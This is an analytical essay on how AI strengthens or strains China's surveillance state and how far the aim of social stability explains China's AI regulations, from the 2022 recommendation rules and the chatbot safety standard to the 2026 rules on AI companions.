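### Cheap and lasting control, or a workaround?

Many writers on digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology by authoritarian governments to monitor, censor and control people, expect AI to strengthen those governments. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an essay on surveillance under Xi, argues that officials can now anticipate protests and suppress opposition before it forms. Weber, in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, argues that AI and data collection are transforming how autocrats stifle dissent. Xu adds that digital surveillance needs fewer human agents and is easier to hide, and that a government that stops protests early depends less on its soldiers.

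Beraja and colleagues suggest that the advantage might last because police demand helps to improve the technology that police then buy. Companies that won a first police contract after local unrest were producing about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses.

The evidence on whether this control is cheap is mixed. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. But Xu found that surveillance raised security spending, and China still employs millions of grid workers. Cheung (2024) interviewed the political scientist Minxin Pei about his book *The Sentinel State*. Pei thinks that "preventive repression", which means acting against opponents before they do anything, relies mainly on the Party's human networks and less on facial recognition.

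Zeng (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, accepts that AI makes the security services more capable but argues that surveillance alone cannot keep the Party in power. The Party also needs economic growth, social stability and a believable ideology, and AI could damage social stability by displacing workers, even as it helps the police. Zeng cites a 2017 McKinsey forecast that up to 100 million Chinese workers might have to change occupation by 2030. Many would be educated office workers, whom the state has little experience of calming. Surveillance can identify them at a protest, but it does not address the job losses that brought them there. The forecast is old and may prove wrong, but the argument does not depend on the exact number.

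Zeng also doubts that the surveillance network works as one system. A single street might have dozens of cameras belonging to different offices, which use incompatible video formats and are reluctant to share. AI is supposed to connect them. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) call this use of AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". They argue that Xi has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. They warn that the push for AI may create new vulnerabilities while trying to remove old ones.

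Two incidents suggest what such vulnerabilities could look like. In 2019, a Chinese AI security company leaked 2.56 million records, including identity numbers, photographs and locations. In Xinjiang, orders to follow the platform led police to act on its errors. Joining more databases would make both kinds of failure more harmful.

Repression can also degrade the data that AI learns from, which is known as the authoritarian data problem. A censorship model needs examples of forbidden speech to recognise it. If censors delete critical posts and frightened people stop writing them, the model has fewer examples, and people who still complain switch to jokes and code words that are missing from its training data. Protest prediction has a similar weakness. When police disperse a crowd after an alert, nobody learns whether it would have become a protest, so the system's successes cannot be distinguished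 from its false alarms. Xu describes a version of this problem in which people who fear preventive repression hide their opinions more carefully, leaving the government knowing less in the long run.

Censorship has become largely automatic despite this problem. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the work, but their review of more than 100 job advertisements showed that companies still hire people to interpret satire, coded language and shifts in what is politically sensitive. The researchers expect better technology to reduce the need for these workers. Developers may also be able to use models trained on data from freer societies. A company in Shenzhen has proposed using Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to find "negative sentiment" on social media, and Guizhou Normal University has suggested using OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents".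 Such models might recognise expressions of anger that censors have removed from Chinese data, though they would probably still struggle with new Chinese code words.

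## How far does stability explain China's AI rules?

The wish for stability largely explains what China's AI rules forbid people to publish and which services are checked most closely. It is a much weaker explanation for why the same rules limit price discrimination or do not restrict research laboratories. It also explains less about the newest rules, on AI companions, because they deal mostly with lonely and dependent users, who are unlikely to protest.

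Three regulations form the core of the system. The first, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms. The second took effect in January 2023 and covers AI-generated and AI-altered media, officially called "deep synthesis". The third, in force since August 2023, covers generative AI services such as chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafted all three, and other ministries co-signed the final versions.

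### What the rules require

The recommendation rules apply to software that ranks, selects and filters what people see online. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, require platforms to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Platforms must be able to intervene manually so that front pages and trending searches reflect "mainstream value orientations". They may not carry news from outlets the state has not approved, and when they find unlawful information they must delete it, keep records and tell the authorities. Companies may not manipulate trending lists to sway public opinion themselves.

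Other clauses have little to do with protest. Platforms that assign work, such as food delivery apps, must protect workers' pay and rest. Sellers may not use a customer's shopping habits to set unreasonably different prices. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, and companies must explain any algorithm that has a major effect on a user's interests.

The penalties don't show whether the "positive energy" clause or the clause on delivery workers matters more to the state. For violations of either, the regulation refers officials to other laws. Its own fine, 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, applies to failures such as not registering an algorithm.

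The deep synthesis rules are more openly political. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), collected in AGORA, a database of AI laws, require services to follow "the correct political direction" and forbid them to harm the nation's image or disturb social order. Providers must verify users' real identities, review what users type and what the system produces, and correct rumours. But the rules also protect individuals, since anyone who edits another person's face or voice needs that person's consent. Providers must also label content that could mislead the public, which can serve both stability and individual protection. A label might keep a fake video of a riot from drawing a crowd, or stop someone from sending money after a fake call from a relative.

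Of the three texts, only the generative AI rules use the phrase "social stability". AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) forbids content that undermines it, along with subversive, separatist and obscene content. The same article bans discrimination and protects privacy and intellectual property. Other articles promote Chinese chips, shared computing power and public training data, and the rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

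### A test for services that can move crowds

All three regulations impose extra duties on services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization" capacity. These services must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms in a government database, the algorithm registry.

The CAC defined the test in 2018 rules, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). It covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and similar services, plus anything else that gives the public a channel for opinion or can incite people "to engage in specific activities". Under earlier rules for online news technology, which the legal website China Justice Observer dates to December 2017, new products were already assessed by their power to influence opinion and mobilise people.

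Under the 2018 rules, a company must do an assessment when it launches such a service, and again if new technology or a surge in users greatly changes the service's influence. The assessment covers identity checks, records of what users post, arrangements for helping the police, and protection against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". China Media Project concluded in 2018 that the rules treated internet users as the source of danger and aimed to make the internet politically safer for the Party.

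That reading fits the text well. The test would cover a small discussion forum but not a bank's AI system, even one that wrongly refused thousands of loans, because the bank's system gives applicants no way to reach one another or the public. If harm to individuals were the main concern, the loan system would be the more obvious one to register.

In practice the test covers more services than its wording suggests, because the list includes so much of the ordinary internet. A chatbot is not on the list and usually talks to one person at a time, so officials have to apply the test to it through the broader wording about opinion and mobilisation. The rules on recommendation algorithms also require regulators to consider a service's number of users and the sensitivity of its data when deciding how closely to supervise it.

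### How a chatbot reaches the public

The main technical guide for a company launching a chatbot for the general public is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard mainly targets services that meet the public opinion or social mobilisation test.

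The company first samples each source of training data and rejects any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering the rest, it checks at least 4,000 items by hand for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must pass. It also runs automated checks on at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 per cent must pass.

Next it prepares a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", a heading that includes subversion and social stability but also pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 concern commercial violations, personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard gives the core-values risks disproportionate attention. It requires at least 200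 keywords for each of them, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination and no minimum for the remaining risks.

Reviewers then put at least 1,000 of the questions to the chatbot and check its answers by hand, and software checks another sample at least as large. To pass, at least 90 per cent of the answers in each sample must be free of all 31 risks.

In a separate test of refusals, a chatbot must refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled questions that it should decline, and may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. The second group must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that avoided every political subject would probably fail. The authorities want chatbots to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

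Under the 2018 rules, the company sends its security assessment to the local CAC office and the police before launch. It also files its algorithm in the registry, giving its type, intended use and a self-assessment. Under the recommendation rules, the company has ten working days after launch to file, and the authorities have 30 working days to process the filing. Ryan and colleagues describe the combined system as pre-approval that keeps politically unacceptable models from the public.

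After launch, the company must screen what users type and suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The standard does not list petitioning as a risk, but if a villager asks how to bring forty neighbours to the county office over a land seizure, a cautious company could easily treat the question as a threat to social stability. The limit on refusals discourages this only if the test includes similar questions.

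It is unclear how strictly companies follow these rules. The standard is formally a recommendation, and CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Where the clauses came from

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has traced the rules' wording back through Chinese state media, scholarship and policy debates. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he writes that the Party's "overriding" goal is to control the technology, particularly for information control and the political and social stability that results. The other two major goals he identifies are dealing with AI's social and economic effects and making China the world leader in AI. He considers leadership in AI regulation a minor bonus.

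The best evidence for the first goal is that officials began with the spread of information and added other problems later. The term "algorithmic recommendation" first appeared in state media in 2017, during a Party backlash against the news apps of ByteDance, which later became famous for TikTok. Its app Toutiao let software choose the stories each reader saw, which weakened the Party's power to set the day's news. Face-swapping videos prompted a similar concern about deepfakes.

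The clause on delivery workers has a different history, which Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows back to a magazine article that went viral in 2020. The article drew on research by Chinese sociologists to describe how delivery apps' algorithms exploited and endangered riders. It caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft rules included protection for them. Companies also had some influence. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, popularised "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it.

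Other government agencies also shaped the rules. The CAC issued the draft rules on recommendation algorithms alone, but the market regulator co-signed the final version, which contained a new clause against monopolistic behaviour. DigiChina's translators think the clause probably reflects that agency's role. The final version also dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", so wider consultation did not always bring more protection for users.

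This history shows who raised each problem, but it is weaker evidence of why officials agreed to act. An official trained in stability maintenance, for example, would also want to calm a public outcry over delivery workers. Sheehan studied regulations that the CAC drafted for public-facing algorithms, and the CAC's main job is controlling online content. Stability would therefore probably look less important in a study that included self-driving cars or medical AI.

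### What changed between April and July 2023

The generative AI rules are a better test because the government published a strict draft in April 2023 and a softer final text three months later. The table compares the final text with the draft in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and public services | Public services only |
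| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take steps to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must ensure it is truthful and accurate | Providers must take steps to improve it |
| Security assessment | All public services | Services that meet the public opinion or social mobilisation test |
| Preventing repeat violations | Retraining or similar measures within three months | Retraining or similar measures, with no deadline |
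| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan if other laws set no penalty | No fines of its own |
| Content and order | Nothing that may upset economic or social order | Nothing that undermines social stability |
| Illegal content | No duty to report it to the authorities | Providers must report it |

Concern for growth explains most of the softening between the draft and the final text. The final text, issued in July, puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and calls for regulation compatible with innovation. The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven agencies, including the economic planning commission and the science ministry, issued the final text. Sheehan, who wrote before the final text appeared, described a lively debate in China about how to keep content controls without stifling a young industry.

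Some of the April requirements were also nearly impossible to meet. Language models sometimes invent facts, so no company could have guaranteed that every answer was true. That would explain the weaker wording on accuracy, but not the exemption for research or the removal of the fine.

Stability explains what the government kept and what it added. It kept the bans on subversion and separatism and gave providers a new duty to report illegal content, and the words "social stability" appeared for the first time. The government also narrowed the security assessment to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which suggests that it was least willing to leave those services unchecked.

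Growth may well be a means to stability, because the Party needs jobs and rising incomes to stay in power. But if strict rules prevent unrest directly and lenient rules prevent it through growth, no rule could count against the stability account. The narrower claim, that the government relaxes other requirements more readily than political ones, is more useful because a future draft could contradict it.

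### State control and light regulation

Two legal scholars emphasise different aims of China's rules. In *Digital Empires* (2023), Anu Bradford of Columbia University describes a "state-driven" model of digital regulation that serves the Party's control and the country's technological power. She contrasts it with a market-led American model and a rights-based European one. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California argues that the AI rules are more lenient than their wording suggests, and are partly meant to signal the state's support for the industry. She warns that this leniency could allow serious accidents.

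The two accounts are compatible if control and leniency apply to different things. A government can insist on political obedience and be lenient about copyright or accuracy. Sheehan ranks information control ahead of industrial ambition, which allows for both, and the July text closely fits that ranking.

Bradford's contrast with Europe fits some clauses better than others. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) also regulates recommendation algorithms, and it requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The Chinese right to switch off personalisation is broader on paper because it has no such size limit. Platforms of that size in the EU must also assess risks to elections, public debate and public security, so concern about the political effects of algorithms is not uniquely Chinese. But the European law, unlike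 China's rules, does not require platforms to promote the government's values on their front pages. It also selects services for its strictest duties by size, while China's test is their power to influence opinion or mobilise people.

Ryan and colleagues give stability more weight than Sheehan does. They argue that "AI safety" in China means keeping AI in line with socialist values and the political stability of the state, rather than protecting users from harm or bias. As evidence, they cite the content bans and the Party's decision to include AI safety in its national security doctrine.

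They are right that political control is central, but they draw the contrast too sharply. The national standard they cite also requires tests for discrimination, invasion of privacy and harm to people's health. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". CSET's translators usually chose "safety" for this standard because they judged it to be mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems.

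The evidence on censorship is stronger. Ryan and colleagues showed Chinese models 200 images chosen as likely to trigger censorship. They examined how often the models responded and what the responses contained, and found controls at several layers of the systems. The results indicate that political controls extend beyond text, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship, because the images were selected for political sensitivity.

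The rules have also created a market for compliance. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship tools to smaller companies, which makes it cheaper for those companies to comply. This may help explain how the government can pursue both control and growth.

### Labels and AI companions

Stability explains newer rules less well. Four agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the police ministry, issued labelling rules on 14 March 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025). Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to add visible labels to some AI-generated content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. The CAC's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the hidden labels build on the deep synthesis rules.

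Labels can help officials contain political rumours, but China also had a more ordinary problem with impersonation. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports more than 120 million views for videos that used a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, to complain about traffic jams and holiday schedules and swear at people. Fraud and impersonation would give any government a reason to require labels, so the labelling rules are weak evidence for or against the stability account.

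The rules on human-like AI companions are a clearer departure. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears suicidal.

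The rules still contain political bans, including those on subversion, rumours and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. Providers must also complete a security assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. This assessment examines how long people use the service, how old they are and how the company handles emergencies, whereas the 2018 assessment concentrated on users' identities, their posts and the risk of mobilisation.

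The rules already seem to be affecting products. On the day they took effect, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that three major Chinese AI services, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced that they were suspending AI agent features.

AI companions are unlikely to help people organise protests. Officials could still count protections for their users, such as the two-hour reminder and the call to a guardian, as stability work in the broadest sense, because the Safe China programme includes mental health care. In the narrower sense of preventing protest and dissent, stability explains the political bans but not these protections.
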